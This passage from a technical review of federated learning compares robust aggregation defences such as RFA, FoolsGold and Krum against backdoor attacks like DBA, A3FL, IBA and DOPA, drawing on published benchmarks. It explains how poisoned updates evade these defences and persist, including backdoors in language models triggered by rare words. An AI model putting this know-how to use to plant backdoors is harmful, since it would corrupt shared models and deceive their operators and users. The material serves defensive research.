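Xie and colleagues also measured how far the malicious updates were from RFA's geometric median and how much weight FoolsGold gave them. In this table, the distances for DBA are averages over the malicious clients, and the weights are totals:

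| Dataset | Distance under RFA, DBA | Distance under RFA, undivided | FoolsGold weight, DBA | FoolsGold weight, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | 1.25 | 2.57 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 169 | 196 | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 230 | 431 | 2.35 | 0.99 |

The malicious updates were closer to the median on all four datasets, as the simplified case predicts. The attack's success may explain part of the difference, because four malicious clients also pull the median towards themselves.

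FoolsGold failed to detect the four clients at all on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it detected some similarity among them, which Xie and colleagues attribute to their shared target label, and gave three of them weights between 0.26 and 0.37. Even so, the four clients' combined weight was more than twice that of the single attacker.

The comparison exaggerates the benefit of splitting the trigger, because DBA had three or four malicious clients in each round and the undivided attack had one. On MNIST, the single attacker probably failed because nine honest clients outweighed it. FoolsGold can't have stopped it, since FoolsGold gave it the full weight of 1.00. A test of whether splitting hides the attackers would compare four clients with one piece each to four clients each with the whole trigger.

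One of Xie and colleagues' additional experiments comes closer to this. It used single-shot attacks under plain averaging and let the single attacker poison as many rounds as the DBA group, with proportionally fewer poisoned examples each time. DBA still did better on the loan data and MNIST, but the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Xie and colleagues say this comparison isn't entirely fair either, because one client attacks several times while each DBA client attacks only once.

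On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, DBA got past both defences more easily when the honest clients' data differed more. This is expected of RFA, since malicious updates stand out less when honest ones are scattered. It is less expected of FoolsGold, which is supposed to work best when honest clients differ. But FoolsGold looks for clients with unusually similar updates, so it can't detect malicious clients if they are no more alike than honest ones.

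### Triggers fitted to the model

Other attackers use the shared model to choose the trigger. They optimise it to exploit patterns that the model already associates with their target class, so the malicious updates have less to change than with a fixed white square, which the model must learn from scratch.

*A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) optimises a small patch of pixels in this way. A patch that works on the malicious client's own model often stops working on the shared model, because honest updates and defences change the model in ways the attacker can't foresee. To prepare for an especially unfavourable change, the attacker copies the shared model, trains the copy to give correct answers despite the patch, and looks for a patch that fools both models. As the patch changes, the attacker keeps training the copy to resist it. A patch that survives this process is likely to survive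 ordinary training by honest clients too.

The attack in Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues' *IBA* (2023) trains a second neural network to produce a faint pattern for each image, instead of using one patch for all images. It limits how much any pixel can change so that people don't notice the pattern. The malicious client then trains the shared model to respond to these patterns. The client keeps its update close to the shared model, which helps against defences based on distance, and mainly changes parameters that honest clients rarely alter, which helps the backdoor last.

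No aggregation rule can fully defend against optimised triggers. Dao and colleagues found that these triggers could fool a CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had poisoned it. Against an unpoisoned model, such a trigger is an adversarial example, like those discussed earlier in connection with rare inputs. The model would have this weakness even if the server discarded every malicious update.

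### Five attacks under the same conditions

Dao and colleagues' benchmark, BackFed, compares the defences under more realistic client participation than Xie and colleagues' tests. The attacker controls 10% of all clients. Each round, the server randomly picks ten of 100 clients in the CIFAR-10 tests and 30 of 3,550 in the FEMNIST tests. The malicious clients all have different data, and each poisons 20 of the 64 examples in a training batch.

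Each test starts from a model that Dao and colleagues trained with federated averaging. The server then uses the defence for a warm-up period without attacks, which lasts 300 rounds on CIFAR-10, before 300 rounds of attack. The table shows the average attack success rate over the last 30 of these rounds, in per cent:

| Dataset | Attack | FedAvg | RFA | FoolsGold | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
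| CIFAR-10 | Fixed trigger | 58.2 | 81.0 | 86.5 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | DBA | 37.8 | 61.6 | 22.6 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Edge-case | 46.6 | 54.0 | 14.5 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | A3FL | 96.9 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | IBA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| FEMNIST | Fixed trigger | 65.2 | 99.4 | 98.3 | 0.2 |
| FEMNIST | DBA | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| FEMNIST | Edge-case | 91.6 | 96.5 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
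| FEMNIST | A3FL | 60.1 | 98.6 | 97.0 | 3.4 |
| FEMNIST | IBA | 97.6 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

The attack success rate was higher under RFA than under plain averaging in eight of the ten tests, and higher under FoolsGold in six. FoolsGold had two clear successes, against DBA and the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, but both are less secure than they look. The edge-case attack's success rate peaked at 92.3% before falling to an average of 14.5%, so a model released at the peak would have contained a strong backdoor.

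Krum did much better against fixed triggers and A3FL, because the client it selected was usually honest. But it failed against IBA on both datasets and against the edge-case attack on FEMNIST.

A3FL was less effective on FEMNIST than on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging. Dao and colleagues think small greyscale images leave the attacker less room to design a trigger. They also found that A3FL's published code let poisoned images contain pixel values that no real image can have, and that fixing this made the attack significantly weaker. Results for A3FL in papers that used the original code may therefore be too high.

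The two defences differed most in the single-shot tests, which used a fixed trigger and scaled-up updates. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.4% under plain averaging, 23.3% under RFA and 100% under FoolsGold. On handwritten characters, it was 87.6%, 0.5% and 100% respectively. This fits their designs, since only RFA limits the effect of large updates.

FoolsGold's failure is still surprising, because several malicious clients attacked together. Krum also did badly on CIFAR-10, with an attack success rate of 75.8%. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the scaled updates being closer to one another than to the honest ones. If the scaled updates also pointed in similar directions, FoolsGold should have discarded them.

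### Why DBA did worse in the benchmark

DBA was less effective than a fixed trigger in all eight combinations of dataset and aggregation rule in the table, the opposite of what Xie and colleagues found. Dao and colleagues attribute the difference to which clients take part in each round. In the original tests, all the malicious clients took part in every round, so the shared model received all the pieces of the trigger each time. Under random selection, it receives different pieces at different times, and training by honest clients can gradually erase one piece before the next arrives.

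A single round rarely includes every piece of the trigger. With ten malicious clients among 100 and ten clients per round, four or more malicious clients take part in only 0.8% of rounds, or two or three rounds out of 300. If the trigger has four pieces, some of these rounds will still lack one because two of the clients hold the same piece. When Dao and colleagues made the malicious clients take part together, as in the original tests, DBA became more successful and its effects lasted longer.

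The number of malicious clients probably mattered too. Xie and colleagues compared several DBA clients with one undivided attacker, but the benchmark used the same number of malicious clients for both attacks. In the simplified case, ten malicious clients with the whole trigger contribute four times as much of each piece as ten clients with one piece each. Splitting the trigger is then a clear disadvantage under plain averaging, and helps only if the defence would have removed most of the undivided updates. RFA and FoolsGold evidently removed too few of them for splitting to help.

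DBA may still be dangerous in a cross-silo system, where the same few organisations take part in every round. It is much less suited to a cross-device system, unless the attacker controls so many clients that every round includes all the pieces.

### Why both defences did worse than plain averaging

The benchmark doesn't establish why the fixed trigger succeeded more often under RFA and FoolsGold than under plain averaging, but some explanations fit the results better than others.

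RFA's guarantee applies when fewer than half of a round's clients are malicious, which was true in almost every round of these tests. Malicious clients make up half or more of a round only about once in 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10, and less than once in ten million on FEMNIST, which has 30 clients per round. Loss of the honest majority therefore doesn't explain why RFA failed to stop the backdoors, and its guarantee doesn't rule out a backdoor even when it applies.

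The shape of the geometric median doesn't explain the result well either. In the earlier example where a tenth of the clients were malicious, the median moved 0.11 towards the backdoor and the average moved 0.10. But those malicious clients had no individual data. If they have different data, as in the benchmark, their updates lie farther from the centre, and the median moves only about 0.08. RFA should then have been slightly better than plain averaging, but it was 23 percentage points worse on CIFAR-10 and 34 points worse on FEMNIST.

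The server learning rate, the fraction of the combined update that the server applies to the model, is a more promising explanation. In a separate test with federated averaging, Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate made the model learn a fixed trigger faster and more strongly, but also forget it sooner after the attack. In the main tests, they set the rate to 0.1 for methods that have this setting. If their version of RFA doesn't have it and applies the whole geometric median, its model moves ten times as far in each round as one trained with federated averaging at a rate of 0.1.

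The CIFAR-10 results for the fixed trigger look very much like a difference in learning rates:

| Rule | Highest success rate in any round | Rounds above 50% after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.5% | 263 |
| Norm clipping | 59.4% | 127 |
| RFA | 95.9% | 70 |
| FoolsGold | 99.6% | 30 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.6% | 20 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.9% | 6 |

Under the last four rules, the backdoor grew stronger and then faded faster, as it would with a higher learning rate. FoolsGold may also take larger steps because its published formula doesn't average the updates.

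The FEMNIST results fit this explanation less well. The fixed trigger was again stronger under RFA and FoolsGold, but it also lasted longer, for 156 and 130 rounds against 48 under plain averaging. A stronger backdoor has further to fall before it drops below 50%, which may explain some of the difference. Running all the rules at the same effective rate would show how much of the difference the defences themselves cause.

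The warm-up period is unlikely to have harmed RFA much. When Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch without an attack, RFA still produced a working model, with 68.9% accuracy compared with 74.8% for federated averaging. FoolsGold reached only 10.2%. The federated averaging figure is close to the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model, which suggests that this test also used CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

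This casts doubt on all of FoolsGold's CIFAR-10 results. A model that predicts the same class for every image has an attack success rate of 100% if that class is the attacker's target and 0% otherwise, whatever the defence does. The attack tests started from a trained model, which may not have deteriorated this far, but 300 rounds of warm-up could have damaged it considerably. Possible causes include steps that were too large and FoolsGold assigning weights of 0 to honest clients with similar data. The benchmark's version of FoolsGold may also contain an error, since Fung and colleagues' original tests produced nothing like this.

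The warm-up could have affected FoolsGold in another way. If the server kept a history, each malicious client on CIFAR-10 began the attack with about 30 honest updates in it. In the earlier example of sybils that behave honestly before they attack, the similarity of two such clients would pass 0.38 only after each had sent 24 poisoned updates. At this rate of participation, that would take about 240 rounds, and the attack would be almost over by then.

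In the CIFAR-10 tests, 41% of rounds included exactly one malicious client, so FoolsGold had no second malicious update to compare it with, and only 26% included two or more. On FEMNIST, about 82% of rounds included at least two, but the fixed trigger reached 98.3%. The malicious clients had different data from one another and poisoned less than a third of it, so most of each update came from ordinary training. FEMNIST writers also use many of the same characters, so honest clients may have resembled one another about as much as the malicious ones did. In Fung and colleagues' tests, by contrast, sybils with only 20% poisoned data stood out because each honest client had images of only one digit.

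### A single client with an optimised trigger

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested both defences against an attacker who controlled one of 100 clients. The server picked ten clients in each of the attack's 50 rounds, so the malicious client took part about five times. The attacker knew nothing about the defence.

DOPA, like A3FL, optimises the trigger in advance. The attacker trains several copies of the shared model on different parts of its own data and at different learning rates, to imitate the variety of honest clients. It then searches for one trigger that works on all the copies, making larger adjustments when the changes that would improve the trigger are similar across copies. A trigger that works on these varied copies is more likely to keep working after the server combines many clients' updates.

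The table shows attack success rates (in per cent) on CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten rounds after the attack. Neurotoxin is an older attack that uses a fixed trigger and mainly changes the parameters that honest clients rarely update. In the last two rows, most clients have examples from only a few classes.

| Attack | Malicious clients | FedAvg | RFA | FoolsGold | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
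| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 64.8 | 0.6 |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.2 | 27.7 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| A3FL | 5 | 100 | 92.8 | 100 | 7.9 |
| DOPA | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 42.8 |
| A3FL, very uneven data | 1 | 17.0 | 1.7 | 36.6 | 70.6 |
| DOPA, very uneven data | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 46.9 |

RFA did much better in Qin and colleagues' experiments than in Dao and colleagues' benchmark. It stopped Neurotoxin almost completely and greatly weakened A3FL with only one malicious client. Qin and colleagues' description of training has no server learning rate, so plain averaging and RFA both appear to have taken full steps. This supports the idea that unequal steps made RFA look worse in the benchmark. But the attack was also only a sixth as long, so RFA may have only delayed a backdoor that would eventually have succeeded.

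FoolsGold gave little or no protection against Neurotoxin, even with ten malicious clients, and only a little against a single A3FL client. With very uneven data, the A3FL attack worked better under FoolsGold than under plain averaging. Qin and colleagues used the same random seed for every test, so small differences between the results mean little.

DOPA defeated both defences on CIFAR-10, and its success rate stayed close to 100% for the rest of the 2,000 rounds tracked. The model's accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by less than 0.1 percentage points under either defence, so the operator would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

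Much of this success didn't depend on poisoning. In some runs Krum rejected every malicious update, but the trigger still worked 40% to 50% of the time. Qin and colleagues then tested a DOPA trigger on a separate model that had never received a malicious update, and it succeeded on 50.4% of the images. Poisoning had to add only the other half, and the client needed very little influence over the aggregate to do that.

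On Tiny-ImageNet the trigger didn't transfer in this way, and DOPA had a success rate of only 0.9% under Krum. DOPA still reached 83.6% under RFA and 99.5% under FoolsGold, so the poison must have passed through those two aggregation rules. A single client that took part about five times planted a lasting backdoor despite RFA, even though it never had more than about a tenth of the weight in a round.

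Krum was the best of these four rules against DOPA, but its results varied with the data. A3FL's success rate under Krum rose from 11.2% to 70.6% when honest clients' data became very uneven, because honest updates no longer formed a close group. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), A3FL reached a 100% success rate against a version of Krum that keeps six updates per round, when a quarter of the clients were malicious. Krum's low figures in Dao and colleagues' benchmark therefore don't show that it can safely replace RFA or FoolsGold.

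Attacks with optimised triggers don't always succeed. *BackDFL* (2026) tests backdoors in decentralised federated learning, where clients exchange models with their neighbours instead of a central server. On CIFAR-10, IBA had a success rate above 67% against every defence. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic-sign photographs, six defences kept its success rate below 10% when the data were IID. Under Multi-Krum, one of the six, the rate was 4.6% with IID data and 84.1% with non-IID data. The CIFAR-10 model seems easier to fool whichever rule combines the updates, so a defence's results on that dataset may understate how well it works elsewhere.

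### Attacks on language models

Direct comparisons of RFA and FoolsGold mostly use image classifiers, but attacks on language models have been at least as successful. Dao and colleagues used model replacement to attack two small language models, with 10% of clients malicious. The first predicted the next word in Reddit comments, and the attacker wanted it to complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". The second, a compact transformer called ALBERT, classified tweets as positive or negative. Both attacks had success rates above 95%, and the rates stayed that high for at least 200 rounds after the malicious clients stopped. ALBERT's ordinary accuracy fell by more than three percentage points at the start of the attack but then recovered.

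Dao and colleagues give no results for RFA or FoolsGold on these tasks. RFA greatly weakened their single-shot attacks on images, which also used scaled updates, but the attacks on text continued for 200 rounds. The edge-case attack on tweets described earlier is more direct evidence, and it succeeded against RFA without unusually large updates.

An attacker may not need many clients to plant a backdoor in a language model. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer to rate Yelp reviews, with one malicious client among 200 taking part in every tenth round. Their attack used rare words as the trigger and succeeded nearly 100% of the time after a few malicious updates. They didn't test RFA or FoolsGold.

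Rare trigger words could be a particular problem for both defences. A language model has a separate set of parameters, called an embedding, for each word in its vocabulary. If no honest client's text contains the trigger word, no honest update corrects that word's embedding. The geometric median gives each client one weight for its whole update, so a malicious client's change to this embedding still reaches the global model, in proportion to that client's weight. The coordinate-wise median would block the change, because most clients would send 0 for those parameters. FoolsGold compares only the output layer of a deep network, so it would miss the change unless the model uses the same parameters for its embeddings and output layer, as Dao and colleagues' Reddit model does.

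## Combinations and repairs

FoolsGold misses lone attackers, and RFA lets through small shifts that persist over many rounds. Most repairs address only one such weakness.

### FoolsGold with Multi-Krum

Fung and colleagues suggest running FoolsGold together with Multi-Krum, which discards the updates farthest from their neighbours. They tested this on MNIST with ten honest clients, five label-flipping sybils and one client attempting model replacement. They set Multi-Krum to discard one update per round.

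| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 69.9% | 0.10% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.8% | 98.2% |
| Both | 91.6% | 0.21% |

With FoolsGold alone, the attack success rate is 0.10% even though FoolsGold missed the lone attacker, so this column evidently counts only the sybils' success. The lone attacker's damage appears as lost accuracy. With both defences, accuracy was about the same as without an attack.

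The order in which FoolsGold and Multi-Krum run can matter. Suppose three honest clients send the updates (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), and an attacker sends (−46, 14). FoolsGold alone gives the attacker all the weight. If Multi-Krum first removes the attacker's update, the three honest updates are equally similar to their closest matches, and FoolsGold gives each of them a weight of 1. If FoolsGold runs first, it discards the honest updates before Multi-Krum runs.

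Combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum also brings back a guess that FoolsGold was designed to avoid. The operator no longer has to estimate the number of sybils, but has to tell Multi-Krum how many lone attackers to expect. If the operator expects one and there are two with different goals, one of them may get through. If the operator expects three and there is only one, Multi-Krum also discards the updates of two honest clients in every round, which leaves two digits out of that round when each client holds a single digit.

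A lone attacker can also avoid Multi-Krum by staying close to the honest updates. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, argue that this breaks the combination of FoolsGold and Multi-Krum, because FoolsGold adds nothing against a single malicious client and their attack defeats Krum with one malicious client out of 20. But they tested Krum alone, which adopts a single update, so an attacker who gets selected controls the whole step. Fung and colleagues' Multi-Krum averages all the updates but one, so a malicious update is more likely to be included but has less effect. The combination does have the gap they describe, but their success rate against Krum can't be assumed to apply to it.

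In their preprint, Fung and colleagues also mention a minimum similarity below which the server would reject an update as too unusual. This could catch some lone attackers, but it conflicts with FoolsGold's basic assumption that honest clients differ. In their tests where each client held data from one class, many honest clients would probably fall below any useful minimum.

### Comparing clients with the shared model

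In *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023) propose CosDefense, which uses cosine similarity, as FoolsGold does. It compares the last layer of each client's update with the last layer of the shared model, rather than comparing clients with one another. The researchers observed that malicious updates tend to have higher similarity scores, so the server leaves out clients whose scores are far above the round's average.

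A lone attacker can therefore get a suspicious score. The method needs no history, so it works when the server picks different clients in each round. For 1,000 clients, it makes 1,000 comparisons instead of the 499,500 needed to compare every pair. Yaldiz and colleagues report that it withstood a state-of-the-art poisoning attack on three datasets.

The weakness of CosDefense is that every client receives the shared model and can calculate its own score. Suppose the shared model's last layer points in the direction (1, 0) and a malicious client wants to send (3, 4), which has a score of 0.6. If it sends (0, 4) instead, its score is 0. The attacker loses the part of the update that points along the shared model but keeps the rest. Like FoolsGold, CosDefense ignores changes the attacker makes to earlier layers.

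### Averaging small groups before taking the median

Bucketing addresses RFA's tendency to follow the largest group of similar clients. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into small buckets, averages each bucket, and takes the geometric median of those averages.

In the earlier example, 51 clients send 1 and 50 send −1, so the median is 1 although the average is close to 0. If the server pairs the clients at random and averages each pair, about half of the pairs contain one client of each kind and average 0. About a quarter average 1 and a quarter −1, so the median of the pair averages is almost certain to be 0, which is close to the overall average.

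Karimireddy and colleagues prove that grouping clients into buckets of s divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s. With pairs, the typical distance falls by about 29%. But one malicious client contaminates its whole bucket. If five of 25 clients are malicious, pairing produces 13 buckets, of which at most five, or 38%, are contaminated. Buckets of three would reduce the total to nine, so five contaminated buckets would be a majority.

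Their guarantee for RFA with bucketing is that the expected squared error of the aggregate is at most a constant times

δρ²

where δ is the share of malicious clients and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates. The error disappears when there are no attackers, which isn't true of RFA alone. To obtain this guarantee, the operator has to choose the bucket size from an estimate of δ. For example, if 5% of clients are malicious, buckets can hold up to nine clients. RFA by itself doesn't require such an estimate.

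In experiments, Karimireddy and colleagues simply used pairs. This table gives accuracy on non-IID MNIST data, in per cent:

| Test | RFA | RFA with bucketing | Average with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker, some digits much rarer than others | 82.60 | 97.34 | 98.74 |
| Mimic attack by 5 of 25 clients | 78.93 | 91.17 | 92.67 |

The spread across runs of the mimic test also fell, from about 9 percentage points to 0.5. Krum gained slightly more than RFA from bucketing in that test, but still reached only 53.15% accuracy.

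Bucketing is less useful against attackers who push steadily in one direction. In the simplified case used earlier, attackers who make up 10% of clients can move the geometric median by at most 0.11. Pairing shortens the individual parts of honest updates from 1 to 0.71, but it also puts at least one attacker in about 19% of the buckets, and the limit rises to 0.17. Attackers only have to send longer updates to offset the averaging within each bucket.

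Fenaux and colleagues' results for a similar rule, median-of-means, confirm that this gap matters for backdoors. Median-of-means averages the updates within random groups of clients and then takes the coordinate-wise median of those averages. It withstood one malicious client out of 20, but with two, the attack success rate was 99.81%. Repeating the random grouping ten times and averaging the results made no meaningful difference. Karimireddy and colleagues designed bucketing to protect the model's overall accuracy and left backdoors as an open problem.

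### Sending running averages

Client momentum reduces the random scatter in which attackers can hide small shifts. Instead of sending its latest gradient, g, each client sends a running average, m, which it updates in every round:

m becomes (1 − β)g + βm

With β = 0.9, m is roughly an average of the last ten gradients. If the random parts of an honest client's gradients are independent, the random part of m settles at about 0.23 times the length of the random part of a single gradient. A shift that malicious clients repeat in every round keeps its full length.

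In the simplified case, attackers with 20% of the weight could move the geometric median by about 0.26. If honest updates differ only because of sampling noise, momentum with β = 0.9 reduces this shift to about 0.06. Like bucketing, momentum reduces the spread of honest updates, but it doesn't increase the share of contaminated inputs.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum removes the permanent error that affects rules without a memory. When clients have the same data distribution and the aggregation rule meets their definition of robustness, the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is at most about

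σ√((1/n + δ)/T)

up to a constant and smaller terms, where n is the number of clients and σ² is the variance of the honest gradients. This goes to zero as training continues. Attackers still slow training down. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, the expression is about 2.4 times as large as with none, so it takes six times as many rounds to reach the same value.

RFA meets the definition of robustness only when the server adds bucketing, so the guarantee requires both repairs. If clients' data differ, the bound also contains a term proportional to δζ², where ζ² measures how much honest clients' gradients differ on average. More training doesn't reduce this term, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid it in general. It disappears if there are few enough attackers and one shared model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, which large neural networks sometimes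 come close to doing.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, momentum generally improved RFA and the other aggregation rules, especially against attacks that hide small shifts among honest updates. On non-IID MNIST data, momentum alone wasn't enough against these attacks, and adding bucketing helped.

Momentum needs clients that take part often and keep the same identity. A phone that the server picks once in 10,000 rounds has no recent gradients to average. Momentum also doesn't remove the lasting differences between clients' data, so an attacker can still hide a shift among them. It offers little protection against a backdoor on rare inputs if honest clients have no data that contradicts the backdoor.

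Karimireddy and colleagues recommend replacing RFA with centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's aggregate, limits how far each client's vector can be from it, and averages the results. The method is compatible with secure aggregation, and they found that one pass was usually enough, so it needs less communication than RFA's three passes. Under the mimic attack on non-IID data, it reached 91.53% accuracy even without bucketing. However, the operator has to choose the distance limit, and the proof covers only up to 10% malicious clients. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend RFA with bucketing and momentum when a suitable limit is hard to find.

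### Voting on each parameter

RFA can let through a change to parameters that no honest client touches, such as those for a rare trigger word. The robust learning rate deals with this by having the server count, for each parameter, how many clients' updates would raise it and how many would lower it. If the difference reaches a chosen threshold, the server applies the average change. Otherwise it applies the opposite of that change.

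Suppose ten clients take part and the threshold is four. If two malicious clients raise a parameter for the trigger word and the other eight leave it alone, the difference between the number of clients raising it and the number lowering it is two. This is below the threshold, so the server lowers the parameter, which works against the backdoor. Four sybils would be enough to reach the threshold.

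The rule treats honest minorities the same way. If only two hospitals have patients with a certain disease, the server may reverse what they have learned about it, which is worse than ignoring them. Honest updates also become mostly noise late in training. If each of ten clients were equally likely to raise or lower a parameter, the vote would fall short of the threshold 66% of the time, and the server would then reverse any small improvement left in the average.

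In BackFed, Dao and colleagues found the robust learning rate partly effective against optimised triggers. It also has a practical advantage over FoolsGold, because it needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs. Secure aggregation can provide both sums if clients report their signs honestly.

### Combining a filter with a clean-up

Fenaux and colleagues argue that combinations fail when their parts have the same weakness. They classify attacks by the average distance between malicious and honest updates. Outlier filters and robust aggregation rules work best against distant updates. Removal methods, which retrain the shared model on a small clean dataset, work best against backdoors that changed the model only slightly. A combination is secure if the removal method can erase every backdoor small enough to pass the filter. By this reasoning, FoolsGold and Krum together are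 an incomplete defence because neither removes a backdoor already in the model.

To test this, they assumed an attacker who knows the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest update before sending anything. This attacker is much stronger than a real client, so a defence that works against it should also work against weaker versions of the same attacks. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 20 clients, at most eight of them malicious. Their removal method fine-tunes the model on 2,000 clean images, fewer than an average client holds, and limits the size of each training step.

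Two of the filters are new here. FLAME groups updates by the angles between them, shortens those it accepts and adds noise. Multi-Metrics scores updates by three measures of distance and keeps the best 30%. The table shows how many malicious clients it took to break each defence, and the results after adding fine-tuning:

| Defence | Attackers needed alone | Attackers needed with fine-tuning | Attack success | Accuracy |
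|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.66% | 74.86% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.87% | 76.03% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.51% | 79.56% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.86% | 83.50% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.73% | 79.11% |

Fine-tuning alone failed against one attacker, who reached an 87.47% success rate. The three successful combinations also worked on non-IID CIFAR-10 data and on MNIST.

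These results are encouraging, but the paper calls the three combinations "undefeated" despite a good deal of damage. Fenaux and colleagues treat an attack as stopped if its success rate is below 50%, and with Multi-Metrics the trigger still worked on more than a third of images. Accuracy was also 5 to 10 percentage points below the 84.64% that an undefended model reached with eight attackers.

Fine-tuning probably would not make RFA effective. The three successful filters all discard some updates, whereas RFA only limits their influence. Norm clipping and median-of-means also only limit influence, and fine-tuning did not close the gap for either of them. Fine-tuning would be easy to add to RFA because it operates only on the finished model and works under secure aggregation, but the operator would have to obtain clean data, which neither RFA nor FoolsGold requires.

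The theory also depends on distance being the main measure of an attack's strength. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on that filter combined with fine-tuning, so they reuse their attacks. But two updates of the same length can plant backdoors that differ greatly in how well they survive retraining. An attacker could look for changes that pass the filter and that clean data rarely corrects. Fenaux and colleagues tested Neurotoxin, which tries to avoid parameters that honest training changes, and its success rate stayed below 4%, but that version didn't adapt to the defence. Optimised triggers such as DOPA's would be another hard test, because fine-tuning on clean images can't be expected to remove a weakness that clean models also have.

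### Similarity checks on hidden updates

Combining FoolsGold with RFA seems natural, since FoolsGold reduces the weight of similar updates and RFA limits the influence of distant ones. A server that sees every update could use FoolsGold's weights when it computes the geometric median. If six sybils send nearly the same update and a seventh attacker sends a very large one, FoolsGold could remove the six and RFA could limit the seventh's influence.

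Using FoolsGold's weights in RFA's geometric median can also make the result worse. With honest updates (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3) and a lone attacker's update (−46, 14), RFA alone returns (1, 2), but the combination returns (−46, 14) because FoolsGold gives the honest clients zero weight. The operator would first need a separate check that catches the lone attacker, as with Multi-Krum.

The combination also gives up RFA's main advantage, which is that the server never sees an individual update. Secure multi-party computation can restore this privacy, but it has drawbacks. Each client splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers. For example, 5 can be split into 17 and −12. Neither server can recover the 5 alone, but by exchanging masked values they can multiply hidden numbers and so compute the similarity of two updates.

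For 100 clients and an output layer of 5,000 parameters, the dot products alone take about 25 million multiplications on hidden numbers per round. The servers must then find maximums, divide and take logarithms, which are harder to do on hidden numbers. They can save work by revealing the similarities and calculating the weights openly, but they would then learn which clients have similar data. In either version, privacy depends on the two servers not sharing what they receive.

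Bucketing can reduce RFA's communication, but it reveals more to the server. If the clients in each bucket use secure aggregation, the server sees only bucket averages. It can compute their geometric median without further help from clients, so each client sends its update once instead of three times and has no Weiszfeld weight to misreport. Larger buckets hide individual clients better but are more likely to contain an attacker. With 10% of clients malicious, about 47% of buckets are contaminated at size six and 52% at size seven. The geometric median tolerates contamination in fewer than half of the buckets, so the server can't safely go beyond six.

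FoolsGold gains little from bucketing, because averaging makes the sybils' updates less similar, and FoolsGold relies on that similarity to detect them. If two identical sybils are placed in separate pairs, each with an unrelated honest client whose update is equally long, the similarity of the two averages is only 0.5. In buckets of three it is 0.33, which is too low for FoolsGold to reduce their weight when the other buckets differ strongly.
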